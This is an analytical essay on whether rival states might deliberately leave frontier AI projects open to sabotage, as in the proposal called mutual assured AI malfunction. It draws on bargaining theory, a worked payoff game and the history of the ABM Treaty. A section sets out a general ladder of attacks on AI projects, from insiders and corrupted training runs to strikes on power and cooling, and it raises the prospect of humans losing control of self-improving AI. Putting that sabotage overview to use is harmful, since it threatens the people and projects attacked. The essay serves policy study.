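# Leaving AI Infrastructure Open to Attack as a Commitment Between Rival States

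## How staying open to attack can make a promise believable

Retained vulnerability means deliberately leaving something valuable open to attack when some defense is possible. In artificial intelligence, it is a proposal for how rival governments might coexist while one of them builds systems far more capable than today's. A state that could bury, guard or scatter its most advanced AI projects would choose not to, so that a rival could disable them if they became an attempt to gain an AI lead large enough to put other states at its mercy. The Cold War model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most defenses against each other's missiles. The best-known AI version is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which three American authors proposed in March 2025.

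The proposal addresses a problem of trust. Suppose the United States pulls well ahead in AI and its president promises Beijing that America will never use the lead to subjugate China. Even if the president means it, Chinese leaders have little reason to rely on the promise, because it only matters once the lead is large, and by then nobody could make an American government keep it. Russia would not be reassured by such promises either, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A rival that can't trust the promise may launch a preventive attack to stop the other state from becoming stronger later.

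### The commitment problem

Political scientists say two sides face a commitment problem when both would prefer some deal to a fight but can't strike it, because at least one would later gain by breaking it and no authority exists to enforce it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account. Because wars are destructive, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war ends in. An explanation of a war between clear-headed governments therefore has to show what kept them from that deal. Sometimes governments hide what they know about their own strength and resolve because they can gain by bluffing. Even when they have all the information they need, they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain.

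His model of broken bargains has two states dividing a prize in every period. State A is rising. Its chance of winning a war is p₁ today and will be p₂, a higher number, from tomorrow on. Once A is stronger it will demand more, and B will give way. To get through today without a war, A can offer concessions, but the most it can hand over today is the whole of today's prize. Tomorrow's share it can only promise, and tomorrow it will have no reason to pay. B does better to attack at once if

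δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period compared with the present one.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reworked the argument so that war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute, which gives a condition that is easier to interpret. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the coming rise in its opponent's chance of winning. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Powell found the same mechanism behind wars that start because striking first gives an advantage, and behind wars over territory that is itself a source of military strength. In each case there is a large, rapid shift in power, and the side that gains cannot commit to how it will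 act later.

The governments in these models go to war without being mistaken or malicious. Fearon assumes that each understands the other's motives perfectly, so better information about intentions would not help. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it would never be invaded. Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might in principle have placated them by promising not to press too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon judges such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He argues that this made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

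Advanced AI could make the shift in power much larger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they identify two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is the one Fearon described. Penalties that look heavy now may look trivial to a government that AI has made enormously richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that officials change, and the same officials may want different things once dominance is within reach. Even a rival that believes America's intentions are good now therefore has grounds to doubt its future ones. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining a decisive advantage that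 would bind it afterwards.

Patell and Guest doubt that this hardest case is the realistic one. Chinese leaders may be unsure that AI can deliver dominance, that the United States is on course for it, or that Washington would want to crush them. They may also expect any lead to be temporary. Delaney adds that even a dominant America could lose more than it gained by subduing China, through lost trade or the risk to its cities from surviving nuclear weapons. Given such doubts, a promise only has to keep the fear of domination below the level at which an attack looks worthwhile, which is much easier than removing that fear entirely.

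Fearon briefly describes a way out. A rising state can gain by limiting the sources of its new strength, because a weaker neighbor then has less reason to attack it. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that won territory let its rivals make matching gains, as an example. Exposure is a related practice, in which the leading state keeps growing but leaves the source of its growth where a rival can cut it off.

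### Hostages as security for a promise

People who could not rely on courts have long secured their promises by giving hostages. In game theory, a hostage is anything that a party values and leaves within another's reach as security for its good conduct. Giving a hostage is a commitment device, a step that a party takes now to make breaking its word later harder or less rewarding.

The economist Thomas Schelling brought the idea into modern strategy. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) points out that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, which is useful to them because nobody would lend money to a firm that could not be sued. He also describes a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but cannot trust the prisoner's promise not to go to the police. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might make the promise believable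 by confessing to something that would expose him to blackmail, or by committing such an act in front of the kidnapper. Later in the book, he describes the nuclear standoff as a modern exchange of hostages, in which each side holds the other's population at risk while those people stay in their own homes.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) uses the simplest case to show how much a hostage must be worth to make a promise believable. An employer decides whether to pay for a new employee's training, and the employee, once trained, can stay or leave for a better offer. If leaving pays more, the employer foresees it and doesn't pay for the training, which leaves both worse off. Now suppose the employee first posts a hostage, meaning something they would lose by leaving early, such as the expense of a house bought near the job. The employee will stay if the hostage is worth more to them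 than the extra gain from leaving. This doesn't require any change in the employee's character. The employee will also offer the hostage without pressure, because the employer won't pay for the training otherwise.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes reciprocal steps that safeguard a relationship from one-sided moves that gain ground on an opponent, and notes that both usually involve specialized investments that can't be undone. A hostage given as a safeguard should be valuable to the giver and nearly worthless to the holder. Parisi (2017) retells Williamson's illustration of a besieged king who must surrender one of his two daughters and sends the uglier one, so that her captors will be less tempted to run off with her. A data center suits this purpose fairly well, since a foreign power can wreck it from a distance but cannot carry it away. The trained AI model inside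 is a poor hostage because a rival that can reach its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy and use them. A state that wants to offer its AI project as a hostage therefore has reason to leave it open to sabotage without also leaving it open to theft, as far as it can.

Parisi also mentions that the holder of a hostage may not know what it is worth to the giver. The same problem applies to AI infrastructure. A rival that can destroy three large computing sites has a strong hold on a state with only those three, but a weak one if the state has a fourth that nobody has found.

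### Removing the ability, or removing the reward

A government that wants others to believe its promise of restraint can destroy its ability to break the promise, or it can keep that ability but ensure that it would lose more than it gained by using it. In Schelling's example of the first approach, two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to ruin the island. If they exchanged hostages instead, the island would stay usable, but each country would leave it alone for fear that the other would harm the hostages it had given up.

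Patell and Guest call steps that remove the option "foreclosure guarantees". For AI, these might mean building systems that lack the skills needed to overpower another state, or that reliably refuse to use them. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would be completely reassured. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and outsiders would have to check every known system and make sure that no secret one exists. A harmless system might also help invent dangerous technologies or build a successor without the restriction.

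A state can also make breaking its promise less rewarding while keeping the ability to break it. This is less demanding than giving up that ability, but most such measures weaken as the state's lead grows. A public pledge puts a government's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state may stop caring what foreigners think. Spending money to show good faith works even less well. Patell and Guest observe that an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from reassuring its rivals, so it would be at least as willing to pay.

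A state that leaves its AI infrastructure open to attack can still break its promise and bid for dominance at any time, but it risks losing the project and the money and time already invested in it. This threat is better timed than the threat to a state's reputation, because sabotage comes during the attempt, while foreign anger comes after the promise is broken, when it may no longer hurt. Exposure also has an advantage over an ordinary hostage. Executing a captive prince hurt the father who broke his oath but did not stop his army, whereas wrecking an AI project both hurts its owner and halts the bid. Exposure therefore combines deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in return for an act, with deterrence by denial, which makes the act likely to fail.

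In accident law, the "last clear chance" belongs to whoever could still have prevented a collision after the other party no longer could. Schelling borrowed the phrase to describe how a bargainer commits himself by leaving that chance to his opponent. A state that leaves its AI infrastructure open to attack gives its rival the last clear chance to stop a bid, which is worth something only while the rival can still act on it.

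### What there is to attack

A frontier AI project consists of the computing sites, staff, software and model weights that go into building the most capable AI systems. The sites are large buildings full of specialized chips, which need constant cooling and draw power from the grid or nearby plants. The software runs the training, a long computation that turns data into the weights of a finished model. Fairly few researchers and engineers know how to make all of it work.

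Each of these parts gives an attacker an opening. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, orders the possible attacks from quiet to loud. Spies can follow the work at most companies through a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Insiders, whether planted or extorted, can tamper with weights, training data or the factories that make the chips. Hackers can corrupt the training run or the software that handles faulty chips. No two training runs go exactly the same way, and their results are hard to predict even without sabotage, so engineers may blame the damage on bad luck. If quiet methods fail, an attacker can launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and then use missiles. According to the paper, above-ground data centers currently have no defense against hypersonic missiles.

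Delaney extends the list at both ends. Local criminals who don't know who hired them could cut fiber-optic cables or damage grid connections. Assassins could kill leading researchers. At the extreme, a nuclear explosion high above the country would send out an electromagnetic pulse that ruins electronics across a wide area, most of them unrelated to AI.

The lasting harm from these attacks varies widely. Deleting the weights achieves little if a backup is stored securely, while destroying a power plant can idle a site until engineers rebuild the plant. A state can also remove some vulnerabilities and leave others. Removing them is called hardening, and the methods include burial, active defense, dispersal, concealment and stronger computer security. No single figure captures how exposed a project is, but a government planning an attack will still want to estimate the chance that it would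 stop the project.

### A worked example

A small game with invented numbers shows how the chance of a successful attack affects what both sides do. The leading state chooses between a bid for dominance and restraint. Its rival sees the choice and then decides whether to attack. Let p be the chance that an attack stops the bid. The leader gets 100 if its bid succeeds, −20 if the rival stops it, and 40 from restraint. The rival loses 80 if the bid succeeds. Attacking lowers the rival's payoff by 20, whether or not the attack works.

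Before bidding, the leader will try to predict whether the rival would attack. The rival gives up 20 to attack, and the attack saves it 80 with probability p, so it attacks a bid when 80p is more than 20, or p is above 0.25. A leader who expects an attack can expect 100(1 − p) − 20p from bidding, which equals 100 − 120p. Restraint gives the leader 40, so it does better by not bidding when p is above 0.5.

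| Chance that an attack works | Leader | Rival | Leader's expected result | Rival's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | bids | does not attack | 100 | −80 |
| 0.4 | bids | attacks | 52 | −68 |
| 0.7 | holds back | has nothing to attack | 40 | 0 |

When exposure is between 0.25 and 0.5, the leader bids and the rival attacks. Under strong protection, the rival doesn't attack because it would be a waste of effort. Under high exposure, it doesn't attack because the leader never bids. Since only high exposure prevents the bid as well as the attack, the lack of an attack in the table's top row, where protection is strong, would not reassure a rival.

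Raub's test for a hostage gives the same answer. The leader's temptation to bid is 60, the difference between 100 and 40. A successful attack would take away 120, the difference between 100 and −20. If the probability of a successful attack is p, the hostage is worth 120p, which exceeds the temptation when p is above one half.

A leader can easily enter the middle band by accident. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways in, through insiders, computer networks and the power supply, each with a 30% chance of stopping the project. Together they give a p of about 0.66. If the leader closes one, p falls to 0.51, which is barely enough to make the leader hold back. Closing a second, perhaps only to keep criminals out, lowers p to 0.30, which is in the middle band, where the leader gains by bidding and the attacker gains by attacking.

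The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If the prize for an unstopped bid rises from 100 to 400, the leader holds back only when p exceeds about 0.86, which illustrates the power shift problem. If the value of restraint rises from 40 to 70, the leader's threshold drops to 0.25 and the dangerous band disappears. Doubling the rival's cost of attack to 40 also closes the band, but it does so by letting the leader bid unopposed at any p up to 0.5.

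All of this depends on the rival leaving a restrained leader alone. In the game it does, because it would lose 20 and gain nothing by attacking a state that is not bidding. If there were false alarms, the rival would sometimes attack even a leader that had kept its word.

The leader does best in the top row of the table, so it would harden its project overnight if it could. It stays exposed only if hardening takes time and the rival can see it happening. Suppose p is 0.7 and the leader starts digging shelters that will bring it down to 0.1, plainly in order to bid. A rival that waits will lose 80. A rival that attacks during the digging can expect to lose 44, which is 20 for the attack itself plus a 30% chance of losing 80. So it attacks, and the leader, which could have had 40 from restraint, can now expect 16. This is the logic of Fearon's preventive war, with the shelter in place of the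 growing army. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same logic when they warn that rivals could sabotage an underground data center during its long construction. If the leader can finish the shelter before anyone notices, it avoids this risk, and its promise to stay exposed is no more believable than the promise it was supposed to secure.

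## The ABM Treaty as the precedent

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were each developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which use radars to track incoming nuclear warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them in flight. The radars were enormous and took years to build, so neither government could complete a nationwide defense before the other noticed. In the 1972 ABM Treaty, they agreed not to build one. The treaty is the main historical evidence that rivals will deliberately stay open to attack, though the strength of that evidence depends on what they gave up and why.

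### Why a missile shield looked dangerous

By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow and adding intercontinental missiles faster than American intelligence had forecast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to respond with a system called Nike-X, which would defend the whole country lightly and 25 cities more heavily. Congress had voted about $168 million to prepare for production, although the administration had not requested it. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, opposed missile defense for the cities and gave President Lyndon Johnson his reasons in a top-secret paper, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*.

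He wrote that American security depended on being able to absorb a surprise attack and still devastate the attacker, an ability he called "assured destruction". He assumed that Soviet planners wanted the same ability. They would therefore judge an American shield by the case they feared most, in which the United States struck first and destroyed many Soviet missiles on the ground. Even a shield too leaky to stop a full attack might cope with the missiles that survived, and a country that expected to survive retaliation might be tempted to start a war. That would undermine crisis stability, which exists when neither side gains by striking first as tension rises.

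McNamara's staff estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out nuclear exchange in 1976, with and without a shield:

| American shield | Soviet reaction | US deaths if the Soviet Union strikes first | US deaths if the United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 million | 80 million |
| 25 cities, about $10 billion | None | 15 million | 15 million |
| 25 cities, about $10 billion | 200 mobile missiles | 90 million | 75 million |
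| 50 cities, about $19 billion | None | 10 million | 5 million |
| 50 cities, about $19 billion | 650 mobile missiles | 75 million | 70 million |

The heavier shield would have cut American deaths after an American first strike from 80 million to 5 million. McNamara thought no Soviet government would accept that, and that any Soviet government could undo most of the reduction by building more missiles. The cost of doing so depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought were enough to deter the United States. If 22 million were enough, they could offset each dollar of American defense spending for 25 cents. At 44 million it would cost them a dollar, and at 66 million about $1.67. In every case, he expected both countries to spend a great deal and end up no safer.

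McNamara's figures are less conclusive than his summary of them. He wrote that the shield would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense", but he estimated that the heavier version would still save 25 million Americans from a Soviet first strike, even after Moscow had reacted. He also warned that small changes in the pattern of attack would change the numbers a lot. When the Joint Chiefs met Johnson in Austin that December, their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, objected that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet response, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966). He also argued that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. McNamara replied that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react.

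In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and had McNamara explain over lunch why missile defenses were destabilizing. A photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". The State Department's Benjamin Read later summarized the talks in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. In Read's account, Kosygin answered that the trouble came from offensive weapons, and that an agreement would have to cover those too. McNamara said he wanted limits on both. Kosygin was still shocked by an earlier speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and he complained of a "commercial approach" to the problem.

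According to a letter in the National Security Archive, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later said privately that his government had debated the question at length and that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone. It was evidently not obvious to Kosygin that a government could threaten others by protecting its own people. Five years passed before the two sides signed a treaty.

McNamara did not entirely get his way at home either. In a September 1967 speech in San Francisco, he warned that a heavy American shield would push the Soviets to build enough missiles to cancel it out, but he also announced that the United States would build a limited shield. The University of Toronto Libraries' *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* (1967) summarizes the speech.

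### Protecting weapons and exposing people

Schelling had worked out the principle behind McNamara's argument several years earlier. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he compared the nuclear standoff to a gunfight in the Old West, where each man can kill the other and whoever shoots first survives. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling concluded that peace depends on each side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons that survive an attack. Such weapons are called a second-strike force.

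Each state should therefore protect its retaliatory weapons and leave its population exposed. A state has a reason to strike first if its missiles are accurate enough to destroy the enemy's missiles, or if its own missiles could not survive an attack, since it must then use them early or lose them. Missiles that can kill only civilians give it no such reason.

Schelling argued that an active defense too unreliable to protect a city could still save enough bombers to deter an attack. An even chance of saving Chicago from a hydrogen bomb would be little comfort to the people living there, but a defense that saved a large fraction of the American striking force could guarantee devastating retaliation against the Soviets. By the same reasoning, 200 bombers that were safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival. Schelling also suggested that Americans should hope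 their navy never found a reliable way to detect Soviet missile submarines, because a Soviet government confident that its submarines could survive would feel less pressure to fire first.

This differs from disarmament, and having fewer weapons can make matters worse. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 to succeed. If it starts with 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) mentions that defenses around missile sites might make both sides' forces less vulnerable.

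Politicians had trouble with the rule because most voters want the opposite. At the Austin meeting, McNamara predicted "a strong impulse to protect people, not missiles" if the government defended only its missile bases. His deputy, Cyrus Vance, thought that a shield for 25 cities would soon become a shield for 50, because Congress would hear from the places left out. Under the same rule, data centers should be defended if they are more like missile silos and left open to attack if they are more like cities.

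### The terms

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The full text, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), has sixteen articles. Article I banned any missile defense of the national territory and even "a base for such a defense". Article III allowed each country two exceptions, one site around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have a radius of up to 150 kilometers and hold at most 100 interceptors on 100 launchers. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept the one around its silo field in North Dakota.

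A hundred interceptors could have stopped only a small fraction of the weapons in the arsenals of the time. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) said that the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert and estimated that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Even if every Soviet interceptor had hit its target, more than 2,100 weapons would have got through, over five times the 400 in his estimate.

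Most of the other limits made it hard to turn a small legal defense into a large illegal one quickly:

- Around a capital, a country could put ABM radars at no more than six small sites. A silo field could have two large radars and eighteen smaller ones.
- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior.
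- Neither side could develop, test or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.
- Launchers could not fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly.
- Neither side could give ordinary air-defense missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles, or test them for that purpose.

Under these limits, a government that changed its mind would have needed years of visible construction, giving its rival time to add missiles. Each country checked the other with its own satellites and sensors, which the negotiators called "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with these systems or hide forbidden work from them. They also set up a joint commission to discuss doubtful cases. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests".

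The historian James Cameron notes that the 1972 agreements fit well with Schelling's vision of arms control. Nearly all cities stayed open to attack, and each side could defend some of its silos. Each side could also defend its capital, which fits less well because it protects people. A history published by the Virginia Military Institute attributes the Moscow system to a wish to protect the Soviet leadership. That aim is compatible with Schelling's vision, since someone has to survive to order the retaliation. The cap on silo defenses was stricter than his vision required, but it made sense because the same radars and interceptors could have been the start of a nationwide missile defense.

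### Three decades in force, and the American exit

The American site, near Grand Forks, operated only in 1975 and 1976. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow system, and Russia still runs a modernized version. Neither site could have defended against the new missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. Mutual destruction therefore remained the strategy "by default", according to the history from the Virginia Military Institute.

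The clearest violation was a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, which American satellites found under construction in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one looked out across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed until 1989 that it was for tracking spacecraft. That year the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and the Soviets then dismantled it. Satellites had revealed the violation before the radar was finished, but getting it removed took six years of argument.

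Meanwhile the United States was trying to loosen the treaty's limits. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for a national missile shield based partly in space. Article V banned developing and testing space-based systems. In 1985 Reagan's administration argued that the ban did not cover devices based on new physical principles, citing Agreed Statement D, which is included in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*. Many senators rejected this reading, and Congress refused to fund tests that violated the traditional interpretation.

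Under President George H. W. Bush the favored design was "Brilliant Pebbles", a swarm of small interceptors in orbit. Time reported that Soviet officials warned they would have to pull out of START, the treaty to cut offensive missiles, if the program went ahead. Moscow was treating American defenses as a reason to keep more missiles, the connection McNamara had described in 1966.

By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone, and President George W. Bush wanted a defense against smaller states such as North Korea. He gave notice of withdrawal on December 13, 2001, and the United States left the treaty on June 13, 2002. Workers broke ground on a missile-defense site in Alaska a few days later, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. On June 14 Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.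 In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defenses and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. Russia reacted much more slowly than McNamara would have expected.

In 2026 no treaty limits American missile defenses. The system in service against intercontinental missiles is still small, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. But in January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile defense for the whole country against attacks by any state, including Russia and China. The program, now called Golden Dome, is supposed to include interceptors in space. The ABM Treaty would have banned both the nationwide defense (Article I) and the interceptors in space (Article V).

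### Whether either side chose to be vulnerable

Several historians doubt that either the American or the Soviet government ever chose to stay exposed to nuclear attack. In the usual account, leaders in Washington and Moscow came to understand that this exposure kept them both safe, and wrote it into the ABM Treaty.

One reason for doubt is that the technology was poor, and a government that can't build a working missile shield gives up little by promising not to have one. When McNamara wrote his memorandum, engineers had tested the short-range Sprint interceptor six times, with one complete success, two partial successes and three failures. The long-range Spartan was still being designed. Nobody knew whether the radars could reliably tell warheads from decoys, or how many nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere would blind them. McNamara also noted that if the Army had built its earlier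 system, Nike-Zeus, for $13 to $14 billion, it would have had to tear most of it out almost before it was ready.

Domestic politics also mattered. In *The Double Game* (2018), Cameron uses declassified records of private conversations by Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon to show that they hid their real views on the arms race behind strategic language. Kennedy and Johnson kept missile defense going largely because they feared that dropping it would hurt them politically. Nixon believed in nuclear superiority, but Congress and the public were becoming less willing to pay for it. In August 1969 a Senate amendment to stop the ABM program failed on a tied vote. This evidence suggests that Nixon might have lost the system even if he had not traded it away.

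Some officials also saw arms control as a way to compete. After the 1967 announcement, *Time*'s *Defense The Missing Card* quoted a RAND Corporation expert who described the American ABM decision as a diplomatic move, saying "We were missing a card". In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), John Maurer argues that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger used the negotiations to seek an advantage over the Soviet Union. Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) likewise argues that Washington used the idea of strategic stability in the START talks of the 1980s and early 1990s to tip the nuclear balance in its favor.

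After the treaty, both countries added warheads and improved their counterforce weapons, the ones meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces. This buildup is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the usual account. *Reflections The SALT Process* points out that the offensive agreement that accompanied the treaty limited missile launchers but not the warheads on the missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t* (Podvig, 2008) describes how Soviet modernization in the 1970s made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable and led to a massive American buildup.

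In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Green asks why the superpowers kept racing between 1969 and 1979 if large arsenals on both sides make further competition pointless. He argues that Washington wanted military advantages that it could turn into bargaining power. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a scholarly discussion of the book, sets his question against the older theory that mutual vulnerability makes rivals more peaceful. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Green and Austin Long also argued that Soviet leaders took the American effort seriously and were not confident that their own forces could survive it.

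If they are right about Soviet fears, the treaty met only half of Schelling's rule, because it kept the cities exposed but did little to keep the weapons safe. Schelling came to a similar view. In 1985 he called the treaty "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control", as Michael Krepon recounts in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). Krepon blames the two countries' counterforce programs, which he thinks did more than missile defenses to keep the arsenals large.

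Defenders of the older view point out that the Cold War ended without a major war. The Arms Control Association's *The Revolution That Failed*, a critical review of Green's book, objects that he admits this but treats it as secondary. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, accepts that both sides experimented with ways to escape mutual vulnerability, but maintains that their leaders always knew a large nuclear strike would be futile. The peace is weak evidence for the treaty itself, because the superpowers had also avoided war before it, and fear of even a few nuclear explosions may have been enough to deter them.

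An arms limit can be stabilizing regardless of why governments agreed to it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of such agreements: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that successful treaties have usually served several of these aims at once, because governments rarely agree on a single purpose, and he uses the ABM Treaty as his example. Schelling had written in 1960 that the common interest in avoiding war did not depend on trust or good faith. A Soviet planner who wanted to know whether his missiles would get through needed to count American interceptors, regardless of whether Nixon had limited them out of conviction or because the Senate was about to cancel them.

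A government's motives for accepting a limit affect how long the limit lasts. Each side gave up little by keeping the treaty while missile defenses worked badly and the other side could easily overwhelm them. The United States withdrew when its president wanted a defense against much smaller arsenals and Russia was too weak to punish the withdrawal. The precedent therefore supports the fairly modest claim that rivals can agree to stay exposed when defense looks futile or too expensive. A state that left its AI projects open to attack when it could protect them well would be giving up more than either government did in 1972.

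## The case for leaving AI projects open to sabotage

Supporters of exposure argue that no state can currently protect a large AI project from a major power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that anyone who tries to dominate the world with AI should therefore expect rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and want governments to recognize and maintain it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

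Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the case that September in an essay answering critics. Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same center, thinks the essay may argue for deterrence better than the original paper did.

### A threat whether or not its builder keeps control

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Hendrycks said in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), that a state might use it to find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry an enemy's nuclear missiles, or to design a missile defense that works. Either would undermine the enemy's second-strike force. Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any one weapon than about speed, because a state with superintelligence could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else.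 Countries can live with most military disadvantages, but Hendrycks and Khoja think this one would leave them at that state's mercy.

The builder might also lose control of what it built. Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly gains 100,000 artificial ones, each world-class and working at 100 times human speed. In this automated research loop, called an "intelligence recursion", AI systems develop their successors with little human involvement. According to Hendrycks, the three most-cited AI researchers all think people might lose control of such a process. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, so Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the builder's allies to be alarmed.

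The risk of an accident adds to the commitment problem, because it would give the Chinese government a reason to stop an American project even if that government completely trusted American intentions.

The loop also affects how large a lead a country would need to dominate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country would get that far ahead, and point out that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. A supporter of MAIM replied under their article that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability once progress speeds up. If automation made research ten times faster, a six-month head start would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

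Some people outside the group accept the basic fear. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that imminent superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not developing it, even if it posed no danger to humanity's survival. In a March 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt was still discussing the prospect of self-improving AI.

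### The ladder from espionage to open attack

Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons why states could disrupt such a project. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. Only a few suppliers can make the best chips, and a powerful state could block their deliveries for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses soon would fall behind competitors that spent the same time and money on AI.

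Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the attacks described earlier as an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly hostile steps. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers. At the top, a government would threaten things unrelated to AI or widen the conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues model covert sabotage on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They say they are not calling for attacks. Hendrycks told Frazier that missile strikes would be "pretty needless", since an attacker could disable a nearby power plant instead.

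The lower steps are also meant as warnings. A worried government can start with mild interference to show that it objects and is prepared to go further. If both sides know the ladder in advance, the victim of a cyberattack on a data center is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. Giving a warning partly conflicts with the advantages of secrecy. If engineers blame a ruined training run on bad luck, the sabotage has slowed the project but warned nobody, so a government that wants to send a warning has to let the victim realize that there was an attack.

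Hendrycks and Khoja expect leaders who foresee all this to hold back. They think this requires only a shared understanding of the situation, not a treaty. They expect intelligence agencies and cyber commands to need little persuading, because their job is already to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Few people now regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as its military importance becomes clear, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

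### Vulnerable now, and vulnerable on purpose

So far the argument is mostly a prediction, and the abstract of the original paper presents MAIM as already existing. But the paper also recommends steps to preserve it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell whether it described how the world will work or how it should. The supporter who replied to them agreed that the paper could have been clearer, and separated the two claims.

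The descriptive claim is that states can watch and cripple any large AI project, and that they have good reason to do so if a rival gets far ahead or seems likely to lose control. While this holds, states are exposed whether they want to be or not. That could change if training comes to need fewer chips in one place, or if governments guard their projects more closely or build data centers that are harder to destroy. The normative claim is that states should keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage by rivals even if such changes occur.

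A critical article, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, sums up the combined position as the view that MAIM "emerges naturally, but requires maintenance".

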